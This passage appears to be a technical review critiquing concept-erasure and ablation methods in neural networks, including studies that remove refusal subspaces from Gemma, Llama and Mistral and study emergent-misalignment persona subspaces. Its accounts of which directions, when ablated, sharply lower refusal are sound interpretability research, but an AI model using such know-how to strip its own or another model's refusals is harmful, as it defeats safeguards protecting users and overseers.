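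A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the direction was a poor choice. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe, and converting the probe's weights back to the original scale can give a direction along which activations barely vary. In a larger, pretrained Mamba model, activations varied no more along the Parity direction than along a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but this is almost no evidence about whether the model uses parity.

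### Removing the whole subspace

Jiang then continued the iterative method until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed, and deleted the subspace formed by those directions while the network ran. The loss in behaviour is the fall in accuracy divided by how far the original accuracy was above chance, so 0 means no loss and 1 means accuracy has fallen to chance.

Jiang reports that, on Parity and S3, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the subspace lowered it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by between 0 and 0.039.

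The contrast between removing one direction and removing the subspace may be smaller than this suggests. An appendix lists single-direction drops on Parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which are hard to reconcile with the 4.9%. Removing the subspace still causes a much larger loss for the transformer, 0.95. For Mamba, the exception among the ten, the loss was 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across four runs.

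Jiang concludes that the networks depend on these representations. The evidence for this is stronger in some networks than in others:

| Task | Network | Directions removed | Accuracy of refitted probe | Chance | Loss in behaviour | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| S3 | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
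| S3 | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

In the Mamba-2 networks, the probe fell to chance and the behaviour failed, as one would expect if the networks need the concept. In the LSTM trained on Parity, the behaviour also failed, but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so the information remained in a form that the network's fixed later weights could not use. Jiang identified the same ambiguity in single-direction ablation. It affects most of the results here, since the probe consistently reached chance in only three of the ten combinations for Parity and S3.

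The random control is also milder than it looks. A random subspace of rank k removes, on average, a fraction k/d of the component along any given direction, so deleting 100 of 128 random directions is roughly like ablating everything at f = 0.78. Normalisation then restores some of the lost signal. Iterative projection instead removes the whole component (f = 1) along directions that predict the concept. The control shows that losing 100 dimensions isn't enough to break the Parity networks, but the random and projected subspaces aren't matched for variance.

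On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions as a control was itself destructive, so Jiang also ran the comparison with 32 directions. The transformer then lost 0.83 with the probe's directions removed and 0.04 with random ones removed.

In the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768 numbers per activation, Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions, but the probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, Pythia lost 0.71 and Mamba 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were removed. Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. That is plausible, but it assumes that removing more directions would never restore the behaviour, and removing more directions sometimes restores behaviour in other networks.

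In one small Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 0.514, almost exactly chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. Jiang removed the directions at the last layer, which is followed only by normalisation and the output layer. Normalisation could make a hidden signal readable. Suppose one coordinate is always 1, while the whole activation has length 2 for even strings and 4 for odd ones, with the rest of the vector pointing in random directions. No linear probe can find parity there. Dividing by the length turns the constant coordinate into 0.5 for even strings and 0.25 for odd ones, which the output layer can tell apart. The probe's training may also have missed a linear signal. In either case, a probe at chance doesn't guarantee that the network has lost the information.

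### The count is not a dimension

Removing one direction is enough to stop every linear probe from detecting a two-valued concept such as parity, so the number of rounds does not measure the concept's dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, read it that way when they write that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

The earlier example of two coordinates whose noise has a correlation of 0.5 shows why the iterative method can need to remove more directions. The difference of means is v = (1, 0), but the best probe has weights along (1, −0.5). If the two classes are equally common and the noise is Gaussian, this probe is right 72% of the time. Removing its direction leaves only the direction (0.5, 1). The class averages still differ along it, and a new probe is right 57% of the time, so the iterative method needs a second round, which leaves nothing. Removing v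 instead leaves only the second coordinate, whose average is the same in both classes, so a new probe can do no better than chance.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word embeddings. Removing the difference of means just once made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of iterative projection did, and it disturbed the relations between other words less.

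In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the edit that removes all covariance between the activations and the concept while changing the activations as little as possible on average. In the example, it turns (x, y) into (0.5y, y), replacing the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which contains no information about the concept. A concept with K classes never requires removing more than K − 1 directions, which is one for parity and five for S3. Jiang removed 66 to 100 on average from most of the networks.

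The number of rounds also depends on the coordinates in which researchers measure activations. If we change coordinates in the example so that the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction, the best probe points along the difference of means, and the iterative method finishes in one round instead of two, even though the information is the same. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) proves more generally that the count can't identify a concept's dimension. It criticises a study of video models that counted tens of directions and concluded that the models represent physical variables in a distributed way.

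None of these linear methods removes all the information about a concept. *MANCE* (2026) points out that LEACE equalises the averages of two classes but not their variances, so a nonlinear probe can still distinguish a class with widely spread activations from one with tightly clustered activations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the whole distributions. Researchers choose how many dimensions it keeps, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information.

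These results limit Jiang's criticism, because most studies of language models ablate a difference of means instead of a probe's weight vector, and removing the exact difference should pass the refit check. But researchers estimate the difference from a limited number of prompts. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used 250 pairs of sentences per concept and found that ablating the estimated difference removed almost no readable information from Gemma-2-2B. So researchers should run the check however they find the direction.

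### Information that survives on other prompts

Punglia and colleagues describe a representation of a prompt's language that seems to survive an attempt to remove it. They took mathematics problems in eleven languages, averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for each language, and found the ten directions that distinguish the averages. They did this at every layer of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then removed all ten directions from activations on a different set of problems and trained probes to identify the language from what remained.

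A probe trained before the removal did much worse afterwards. In three of the four models, its accuracy at a chosen middle layer fell to between 24.3% and 35.7%, compared with 9.1% for guessing. A probe trained after the removal was more than 99.7% accurate at every layer tested. Someone using only the original probe would have concluded that most of the language information was gone.

The rule that ten directions are enough for eleven classes applies to the problems used to compute those directions. The ten directions contain every difference between the class averages on those problems, so removing them in principle hides language from linear probes there. The averages on new problems can differ along other directions, so the refit check should use the same kind of prompts as the behavioural test.

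Using more directions helped only gradually. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, ten directions found by a related method captured 47.9% of the squared change in activations from translating a problem. A hundred captured 74.0%, compared with 2.8% for a hundred random directions. The directions were also not entirely specific to language. In three models, removing the directions of greatest overall variance, found without any language labels, also badly disrupted the original probe.

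A larger edit can have a larger effect on behaviour without being a better test. Without any edit, Qwen2.5-7B answered 62.8% of problems correctly and almost always replied in the language of the question. The most accurate edit used ten directions at half strength and raised accuracy to 65.8%, but only 80.6% of replies were then in the right language. An edit using one direction at full strength gave 64.5% accuracy, with 99.3% of replies in the right language. The two edits differ in both strength and number of directions, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. It does show that an edit can disrupt the choice of language even while a probe can still identify the language almost perfectly.

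### Redundancy

If removing one direction changes little and removing several changes a lot, the information may be redundant, meaning that the network has several copies and can use any of them. For this to be true, the information must survive somewhere that one projection can't reach, such as another layer, another token or a nonlinear code, or later computation must recompute it. Linear copies at the same layer and token don't qualify, because their number depends on the choice of coordinates. The activation (y, y) appears to contain two copies of y, but both lie along the single direction (1, 1), so removing that direction deletes them together.

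In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found a likely case of the last kind in Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. For questions the model answered correctly, they removed the direction for a concept in the question during the second pass. All 42 answers remained correct. When they removed ten directions during the same pass, only 6 remained correct.

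They suggest that the later passes can reconstruct one missing concept from the rest of the context, but not a larger part of the activation. This fits their finding that changes made in one pass alone tend to fade in later ones. However, the two ablations differed in target as well as size. The single direction corresponded to one concept, while the ten were those that best reconstructed the whole activation at each layer and token. Removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers correct in the three models tested, so the number of dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the wider ablation's effect. The ten may still have contained more of what the model needed. Removing them one at a time, in a fixed order, would show whether the answers fail gradually or only after a particular direction is removed.

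The number of directions removed mattered less in Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer that Wang and Reid tested. The model kept 72% of its correct answers after losing one concept direction and 64% after losing ten.

Redundancy also makes it hard to judge components one at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) addressed this by testing whether each component matters after some set of other components is removed. A component can therefore count as part of the mechanism even if removing it from the intact model has no effect. The same test would work for directions, but the result would depend on which other directions the researcher removes first.

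### When removing more restores the behaviour

One might expect a behaviour to get steadily weaker as more directions go. Even in a linear model it need not. If a score is w·h, removing a direction u subtracts (w·u)(u·h), which can be positive or negative. Suppose four perpendicular directions contribute 4, −3, 2 and 5 to a score, and the rest of the activation contributes 1:

| Directions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
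|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The score rises at the second step because the second direction was suppressing the behaviour. A strength sweep over the same four directions would follow a straight line from 9 to 1. Reordering the directions would change every score in the rank sweep except the first and last.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) reports a rebound of this sort. Nakamura compared activations in language models before and after safety training, using identically formatted prompts, and measured refusal while removing directions of the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal fell to 80% with three directions removed (95% confidence interval 71% to 87%), rose to 92% with five (85% to 96%), and then collapsed as more were removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B it fell without a rebound, and in Gemma-2-9B removing one direction was enough.

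The rebound could be noise. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, and the intervals overlap slightly. If the two samples were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, but a reversal could have appeared at any of five steps in the sweep, so the chance of at least one this large is about 7%. Comparing the responses prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test. Whether or not the rebound is noise, removing five random directions left refusal at 93%, so a researcher who tested only that rank would have concluded that the subspace had nothing to do with refusal.

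The order of the directions was part of the problem. Nakamura ranked them by how much of the difference in activations they explained, but a direction can explain much of that difference without mattering to the behaviour. In Llama, removing the second direction alone had almost no effect on refusal.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) provides better evidence that the effect of removal can reverse as more is removed. Oskin removed individual components rather than directions. For each next-word prediction, he ranked the components by how much they contributed to the predicted token's logit, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on. In each of four models, between 25 and 37 predictions changed at some point. In 11% to 28% of these, removing more components restored the original prediction.

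Oskin attributes this to dependencies between components. Removing one component changes the inputs to others, so each larger ablation acts on a network that is already computing something different. The same compensation made strength sweeps hard to interpret.

A lost prediction can also return without any compensation, because the prediction depends on which token has the highest logit. Suppose the predicted token has a logit of 5 and the second-highest token has 4. Removing a component that adds 2 to the first token leaves 3 and 4, so the model now predicts the second token. If the next component adds 1 to the first token and 3 to the second, removing it leaves 2 and 1, and the original prediction returns. Plotting the difference between the two logits would reveal this.

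These reversals complicate the search for the smallest set whose removal changes the output. A common shortcut is to test a middle value and then search only the half where the change should lie. This works only if removing more components never restores the original behaviour. Oskin found that the shortcut overestimated the size of the smallest set by up to 25 components.

A related reversal can occur when researchers remove a concept at several layers. For each concept, Henry found a direction separately at different depths, ablated every combination of these directions, and measured how far apart positive and negative examples remained at the final layer. For all 26 concepts tested in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, ablating at all the chosen layers was less effective than ablating at the best single layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating at all the chosen layers was more effective for 13 of 16 concepts.

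Henry suggests that the separation reverses because ablating an early layer changes the activations in later ones, so a direction estimated in the intact model may no longer be the right one to remove. Iterative nullspace projection avoids this problem within a layer by training a new probe after every removal, and one could do the same across layers. The measurements concern separation between activations, so they don't show whether the models' behaviour would reverse too.

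### What the failure rank says about overlap

Nakamura's smaller experiments show that rank may be a poor guide to robustness. Nakamura trained networks with 128 hidden units to give a fixed answer in one region of their inputs, then measured how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the resulting change in activations. Two kinds of network each needed about 51. With 40 directions removed, one kind still gave the fixed answer every time, while the other gave it only 10% of the time.

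Even the robust result is ambiguous. The first kind of network gave the required answer 86% of the time before the ablation and more often after it. Perhaps the ablation pushed the network towards that answer as a default, in which case the network would look robust whether or not it still represented the relevant region.

The rank at which a second behaviour fails is even harder to interpret. As in a strength sweep, it depends on how far the behaviour started above its threshold, but it also depends on the order in which directions are removed and the fraction of the space removed. The removed subspace contains on average 0.2% of an unrelated direction's squared length when 10 of 4,096 directions are removed, but 78% when 100 of 128 are removed. A cross-effect at the latter rank would not be surprising even if the two representations were unrelated.

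The removal method can itself create a cross-effect. In the earlier example of correlated noise, concept A affects only the first coordinate, x. Suppose behaviour B depends only on the second, y, so the two directions are perpendicular. Removing A's difference of means, LEACE and iterative projection all hide A from linear probes. The first two leave B's score, y, unchanged. The first round of iterative projection changes it to 0.4x + 0.8y, which mixes in the coordinate that A affects. The second round reduces the score to zero, which destroys B.

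A fall in B is better evidence of shared machinery when it follows the smallest erasure that leaves a refitted probe unable to read A. If B stays constant after that erasure while A's behaviour fails, B probably doesn't need the linear representation of A at that layer. If a refitted probe can still read A after an erasure, B may be using what remains. Researchers can also calculate how much of B's direction lies in the removed subspace at each rank, and check whether B declines faster than this overlap predicts. These comparisons are easiest to interpret at ranks of one to three, where an edit is least likely to remove part of B by accident.

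## Removing one representation and measuring another

A researcher can test several behaviours at once by building a cross-effect matrix. She finds a subspace for each behaviour, then removes the subspaces one at a time while the network runs, scoring every behaviour each time. Each row of the matrix corresponds to a removed subspace, and each column to a measured behaviour. The self-effects are on the diagonal, and the cross-effects are in the other cells.

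If all the behaviours were functionally separate, every cell off the diagonal would be zero. The matrix can also be asymmetric, because removing A's subspace may change B even when removing B's subspace does not change A. Geometric overlap can't predict this asymmetry by itself, because it is the same in both directions.

### Five kinds of refusal

Sharma and colleagues built such matrices for six instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment covers five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful requests, copyright violations, deception, sexual content, and other breaches of a platform's policy.

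For each kind, they generated 100 requests, using 60 to find the subspace and 20 to measure effects. Each subspace has rank 2 and comes from differences in activations between matched prompts. In this experiment, matched prompts contained the same request, but one included an instruction to comply and the other an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The score is the decision margin between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" as the first word of the answer.

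These are the changes in that score when they removed each subspace completely (f = 1) from Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output:

| Subspace removed | Policy | Deception | Harmful | Sexual content | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −8.17 | −7.82 | −6.71 | −7.78 | −8.73 |
| Deception | −7.86 | −7.86 | −6.99 | −7.55 | −7.25 |
| Harmful | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.34 | −0.23 |
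| Sexual content | +0.70 | +1.03 | +1.31 | +0.98 | +0.31 |
| Copyright | +3.44 | +3.12 | +2.85 | +3.19 | +3.84 |

The cross-effects are large and asymmetric. Removing the policy subspace lowers the score on harmful requests by 6.71, which divides the odds of "REFUSE" against "COMPLY" by about 820. Removing the harmful subspace lowers the score on policy requests by only 0.21. For two of the subspaces, removal makes the model refuse more.

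Averaged over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models, self-effects were between 3.1 and 5.0 and cross-effects between 3.0 and 4.7. Removing random pairs of directions changed the scores by only 0.013 to 0.025. The self-effects were 147 times as large as the random effects in Mistral-7B, 198 times in Gemma-2-9B and 319 times in Llama-3-8B, and the ratios for cross-effects were nearly as high. Removing just any two directions therefore doesn't have the same effect. But a random pair contains almost none of an activation's variation, so the comparison can't show that the effects are specific to one kind of refusal.

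### One readout for every column

The cells within each row are almost equal. The choice of subspace accounts for 99% of the variation among the 25 cells in Gemma and nearly all of it in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, the kind of request matters too. Whichever subspace the researchers removed, the score fell most on harmful requests and least on copyright ones. But adding one number for each subspace to one for each kind of request reproduces about 92% of the variation in the Llama matrix, which leaves about 8% for anything specific to a particular pairing of subspace and request.

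The design makes this pattern likely. All five columns measure the same choice between the same two words, at the same token, after nearly identical instructions. In the linear case, removing direction a changes a score by −(w·a)(a·h), where w is the direction later layers use to compute the score. Here w is the same for every column, so the kind of request affects the change only through the activation h, and the target's own subspace doesn't appear in the formula.

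For example, suppose harmful and policy requests both give an average activation of (4, 3). The policy direction is the first axis, the harmful direction is the second, and the refusal score is 2 times the first coordinate plus 0.1 times the second. Removing the policy direction lowers the score by 8 for both kinds of request, and removing the harmful direction lowers it by 0.3 for both. Each cross-effect is as large as the corresponding self-effect, and the two cross-effects are very different, even though the directions are perpendicular and neither affects the other.

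Sharma and colleagues describe some behaviours as "upstream control points" whose removal spreads to the others, but they removed every subspace at the same layer, so the matrix doesn't establish that any behaviour is upstream of another. They also describe the harmful subspace as relatively isolated, but its self-effect is only 0.47, so removing it hardly changes the refusals it is meant to represent. Removing the policy subspace lowers the same score 14 times as much. The harmful subspace may not capture whatever drives those refusals, in which case its small cross-effects don't show whether the representations are separate.

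The effect of removing a given subspace also varies by model. In Mistral-7B, removing the sexual-content subspace lowers every score by 16 to 18, while removing the deception subspace lowers them by less than 0.6. In Gemma, the deception subspace is one of the two most influential, and removing the sexual-content subspace slightly raises refusal.

Repeating the experiment with eight categories of request from existing safety benchmarks gave a similar result. In Gemma, the subspace for sexual content had an overlap of at most 0.10 with each of the other seven. Removing it lowered the score on sexual content by 4.23 and the scores on the other seven categories by 3.74 to 4.01. A cross-effect can therefore be almost as large as the self-effect even when the overlap is close to zero.

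Sharma and colleagues also built matrices for sycophancy, using five categories of questions: geography, history, mathematics, science, and matters of opinion. These matrices have the same limitation, since all five columns measure the same choice between agreeing and disagreeing. None of the matrices has refusal in the rows and sycophancy in the columns, so they can't show whether removing a refusal representation makes a model more sycophantic.

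### Measuring one subspace and removing another

Sharma and colleagues ablated each category's original refusal subspace but reported the overlaps between recomputed versions. They were concerned that every refusal subspace would contain the model's general decision to refuse or comply, which would make them all look alike. So they pooled the activation differences from all the categories, found the main directions of variation, and called the two that correlated best with the refusal score the "decision subspace". They then removed this subspace from the differences, a step they call residualising, and recomputed each category's subspace from what remained.

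This deletion matters because the decision direction is the part of the subspace most likely to change the score. Suppose two categories' original subspaces share the decision direction, and each also contains a second direction perpendicular to the other's. The original subspaces have an overlap of 0.5, which falls to zero once the decision direction is deleted. Removing either original subspace still removes the decision direction and changes both scores, so the cross-effect comes entirely from a direction that the second overlap measurement excludes.

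The mismatch may also explain an odd result for sycophancy in Gemma. The residualised subspaces for mathematics and science have an overlap of 0.84. Removing the original mathematics subspace lowered the sycophancy score by 3.72 on mathematics questions and 3.15 on science questions. Removing the original science subspace raised the same scores by 0.25 and 0.40. Removing two almost identical subspaces would be unlikely to have opposite effects, but the original subspaces may differ much more than the residualised ones.

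Residualising is better justified in some models than in others. Removing the decision subspace lowered the average overlap between refusal categories from 0.833 to 0.667 over the last 12 layers of Llama-3-8B. It raised the overlap slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.246 to 0.266, and in Mistral-7B, from 0.301 to 0.332. The similarity between categories in those two models therefore doesn't seem to come from a shared decision component.

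### Decision coupling

Sharma and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace. They argue that a subspace close to the decision subspace has larger effects on every category, and they call this decision coupling.

Their paper is inconsistent about how the angle relates to the size of the effect. In the main text, they associate smaller angles with larger effects. In an appendix on the three larger models, they report that larger angles go with stronger effects "in several models" and conclude that cross-effects arise from misalignment with the decision subspace. Later in the same appendix, the strongest effects again occur at small angles, provided the overlap is high.

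The angles and effects at the eighth layer from the output don't settle the matter. Here each angle is the smaller of the two principal angles with the decision subspace, and each effect is an average over the four other categories, ignoring signs:

| Subspace removed | Angle in Gemma-2-9B | Cross-effect in Gemma-2-9B | Angle in Mistral-7B | Cross-effect in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37° | 3.2 | 72° | 1.5 |
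| Policy | 49° | 7.8 | 65° | 15.2 |
| Harmful | 57° | 0.3 | 73° | 0.2 |
| Deception | 75° | 7.4 | 35° | 0.5 |
| Sexual content | 80° | 0.8 | 56° | 16.8 |

The rank correlation between angle and effect is −0.3 in Gemma and −0.4 in Mistral. Both are negative, as predicted in the main text, but five points are far too few to establish a relationship this weak. In Mistral, removing the subspace closest to the decision subspace has one of the smallest effects. Similarly, among the eight benchmark categories in Gemma, the subspace for non-violent crimes is only 10° from the decision subspace, yet removing it changed the scores by less than 1. Removing the subspace for sexual content, which is 44° away, changed them by about 4.

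We would expect some relationship between the angle and the effect even if the categories had nothing in common, because the researchers chose the decision directions for their correlation with the refusal score, and the effect is a change in that same score. In the linear formula, the angle roughly measures w·a, how strongly the readout uses the removed direction. It leaves out a·h, the amount of that direction in the activations, which may be why it predicts the effects poorly. Even a perfect measure of w·a would explain only why one row of the matrix has larger numbers than another, and that difference doesn't show whether two categories share a representation.

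### Shared and private directions

If cross-effects come from what two subspaces have in common, removing only the common part should change both behaviours, and removing the rest of either subspace should change only one. Sharma and colleagues tested this by splitting pairs of residualised subspaces into shared and private parts. They matched the directions of the two subspaces by their principal angles. When two matched directions were within 60° of each other, they treated the direction halfway between them as shared. They treated what was left of each subspace after removing the shared directions as private.

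The split is flawed because it can give both representations the same private direction. Suppose two directions are 60° apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Their shared direction is halfway between them, along (0.87, 0.5). Removing it leaves (0.25, −0.43) of the first direction and (−0.25, 0.43) of the second, which are the same direction with opposite signs. For rank-2 subspaces, the two private subspaces are identical if the directions in each matched pair are at most 60° apart.

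The results for deception and harmful requests in Llama-3-8B fit this, and both pairs passed the threshold. Removing the private directions for deception raised the two categories' scores by 1.68 and 2.30, and removing those for harmful requests raised them by 1.67 and 2.27, so the two ablations were in effect the same.

Deception and sexual content in Llama are a more informative case. Only one pair of directions was within 60°. Removing the shared direction raised the deception score by 0.88 and the sexual content score by 0.91. Removing the part private to sexual content raised them by 2.67 and 2.64, so it affected deception about three times as much as removing the shared direction did.

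For deception and harmful requests in Gemma, the overlap was 0.09, which is too low for any pair of directions to be within 60°, so both subspaces were entirely private. Removing the deception directions still lowered the two scores by 4.38 and 4.09. Sharma and colleagues conclude that shared dimensions often seem to mediate cross-effects, but these two cases suggest that cross-effects can occur without them. A common readout would produce the same pattern.

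### Changing the rank and the strength

Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of directions they removed from Gemma-2-9B. Selectivity here is a ratio, the average self-effect divided by the average cross-effect:

| Rank of the removed subspace | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Ablating a second direction as well doubled the self-effect and tripled the cross-effect. Adding a third left the self-effect unchanged but raised the cross-effect by another third, so the ablation changed the other categories more than its own target. The researchers suggest that later directions capture variation that many categories share, and they chose rank 2 as a compromise. That explanation is plausible, but these figures come from one layer of one model, and averaging absolute values can hide whether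 categories moved in opposite directions.

They varied the strength for the deception subspace only, again at the eighth layer from the output. The cross-effects here are the largest on any other category:

| Fraction removed (f) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, self-effect | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.79 | 3.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B, largest cross-effect | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 2.09 | 3.33 |
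| Llama-3-8B, self-effect | 0.17 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, largest cross-effect | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.50 |

In Llama both curves are nearly straight, and removing half of the subspace produces a little under half of the full effect. In Gemma the curves bend upwards, and removing half produces only 23% of the full self-effect. A weaker ablation still affects the other categories in both models. The largest cross-effect in Llama stays at 1.1 to 1.2 times the self-effect. In Gemma it is about twice the self-effect at f = 0.1 and equal to it at f = 1.

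The sweep therefore rules out the idea that the cross-effects appear only because complete removal is too drastic. It can't distinguish a shared representation from a shared readout, because in the linear case both give a self-effect and a cross-effect that grow in proportion to f. The sweep and the matrix also differ in effect size. For deception in Gemma at the same layer, the self-effect is 3.26 in the sweep at f = 1 but 7.86 in the matrix, probably because the researchers removed different versions of the subspace.

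### A nearly perpendicular direction

A fairer test would use two behaviours that don't reduce to one choice between two words. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject starts to behave badly on unrelated ones.

In one experiment, Nadaf tested whether a model's disposition to misbehave is separable from its ability to portray a bad character on request. He found the disposition direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by varying who the assistant was while keeping the text the same. He found the portrayal subspace by having a helpful assistant quote either a villain or a neutral character. He then projected the portrayal subspace out of the disposition direction. Between 0.986 and 0.994 of the direction remained at the three layers tested, so it had already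 been more than 80° from the portrayal subspace.

These two representations look separate by geometry alone. Nadaf removed the remaining direction from weights that write to the residual stream, then measured the log-probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones and a similar score for portraying a bad author. The misalignment score fell by 0.233 and the portrayal score by 0.460. Selectivity, the first drop minus the second, was −0.227, with an interval from −0.838 to 0.347. The ablation apparently hurt portrayal at least as much as misalignment, its target, though the interval is wide enough to allow some selectivity in either direction.

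The method could detect a selective effect. When Nadaf removed the leading portrayal direction instead, the portrayal score fell by 0.799 and the misalignment score by only 0.048. But all these changes are tiny compared with the misalignment scores, which average −79 and have a standard deviation of 98. The weight edits also barely affected the directions in which fine-tuning writes misalignment. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms, but a reasonable warning that an angle of more than 80° doesn't guarantee a selective ablation.

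Nadaf got much larger effects by intervening during training. He found a "persona" subspace by having the unmodified model read identical text after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace also reduced the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, from 0.902 to zero.

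This apparently complete cross-effect has the same weakness as the refusal matrix. Nadaf scored both outcomes from one rating of how aligned each answer was, so anything that raises alignment everywhere must also lower the narrow score. He also found that removing the subspace only after training eliminated about 36% of the misaligned answers, so a cross-effect may depend on whether the model was trained without the representation.

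The persona subspace had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so removing the subspace might have worked by disrupting that character. To test this, Nadaf projected the assistant direction out of the persona subspace and repeated the training. Misaligned answers stayed at 0.0%, so the effect didn't depend on the overlap. Researchers could use the same procedure on any two representations, A and B, by removing only the part of A that is perpendicular to B and checking whether the cross-effect remains.

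He also added the persona subspace to the original model at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length produced none. This curve is good evidence that the subspace influences misalignment, but it doesn't test separateness because it includes no second behaviour for comparison.

### Three reasons for not answering

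A model may decline to answer because a question is ambiguous, because it doesn't know the answer, or because the request is unsafe. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these three reasons in Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and asking about "the 2006 film" removes the ambiguity. The difference of means over 64 such pairs gave one direction per reason.

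They then steered Qwen3-4B along each direction, both forward and in reverse, at strengths s = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. The effects generally grew with strength. At s = 32, more than 10% of responses broke down into repetition or similar failures, so the researchers drew their main conclusions from s = 16. For each direction, the sweep used the layer where the effect was largest at s = 16, so the curves show best-case results.

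At s = 16 the cross-effects were asymmetric. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on questions it couldn't answer, but not on unsafe requests. Steering along either the knowledge or the safety direction changed how often the model abstained for both of the other reasons. In one case, subtracting the safety direction made the model name an actress for a film character it had failed to recognise.

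The directions are close to perpendicular. Their cosines are 0.190 for knowledge and safety, 0.163 for ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.092 for ambiguity and safety, which correspond to overlaps of 0.036, 0.027 and 0.008. Itai and colleagues take these cosines as evidence of a partly shared component, and note that the pair with the smallest cosine is the one with the missing cross-effect.

Their sweep can be used to check whether such a small component is enough. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.190, adding 16 units of one moves the activation about 3 units along the other. If safety steering affects abstention only through the shared component, then at s = 16 it should change abstention on unanswerable questions about as much as knowledge steering does at s = 3. A larger effect would mean that the safety direction also affects abstention in some other way. The researchers found noticeable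 effects at low strengths, so the shared component could explain at least part of what they saw.

The overlap between the ambiguity and safety directions can't explain why only safety steering had a cross-effect, because steering by 16 units along either direction moves the activation about 1.5 units along the other. A threshold may be responsible. The unsteered model abstained on every unsafe request, so it may start so far above the threshold for abstaining that a small push would leave the abstention rate at 100%. A continuous score such as a log-probability would reveal such a push.

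Itai and colleagues also describe a finding by Joad and colleagues that many kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct directions. Steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing ones it should answer. This is again consistent with several representations feeding one decision.

### Measuring the other representation directly

All these experiments measure the network's output, where the effects of different representations have already combined. Wollschläger and colleagues propose testing representational independence inside the network, by measuring whether ablating one direction changes the cosine between the activations and a second direction. In effect, this replaces each behaviour in the cross-effect matrix with a measurement of that behaviour's representation.

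They introduced the test because perpendicular directions turned out to interact. In Gemma 2 2B, they took two perpendicular directions that both influence refusal and ablated each in turn on 128 prompts. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. The ablation itself leaves a perpendicular component unchanged, so the later layers must have used one direction in computing the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found directions that each influenced refusal but hardly affected one another, which they take as evidence that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Because they searched specifically for directions with this property, the result shows that such directions exist, but not that the network's normal processing is divided along them.

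The cosine is a slightly awkward measure here because it depends on the length of the whole activation. Removing the first coordinate of (3, 4) gives (0, 4), and the cosine with the second axis rises from 0.8 to 1 although the second coordinate is still 4. In a real model, one direction usually accounts for little of the activation's length, so the distortion is small. If the ablated direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the activation, the other cosines rise by about 0.5%. Reporting the activation's component along the measured direction alongside the cosine would avoid the problem.

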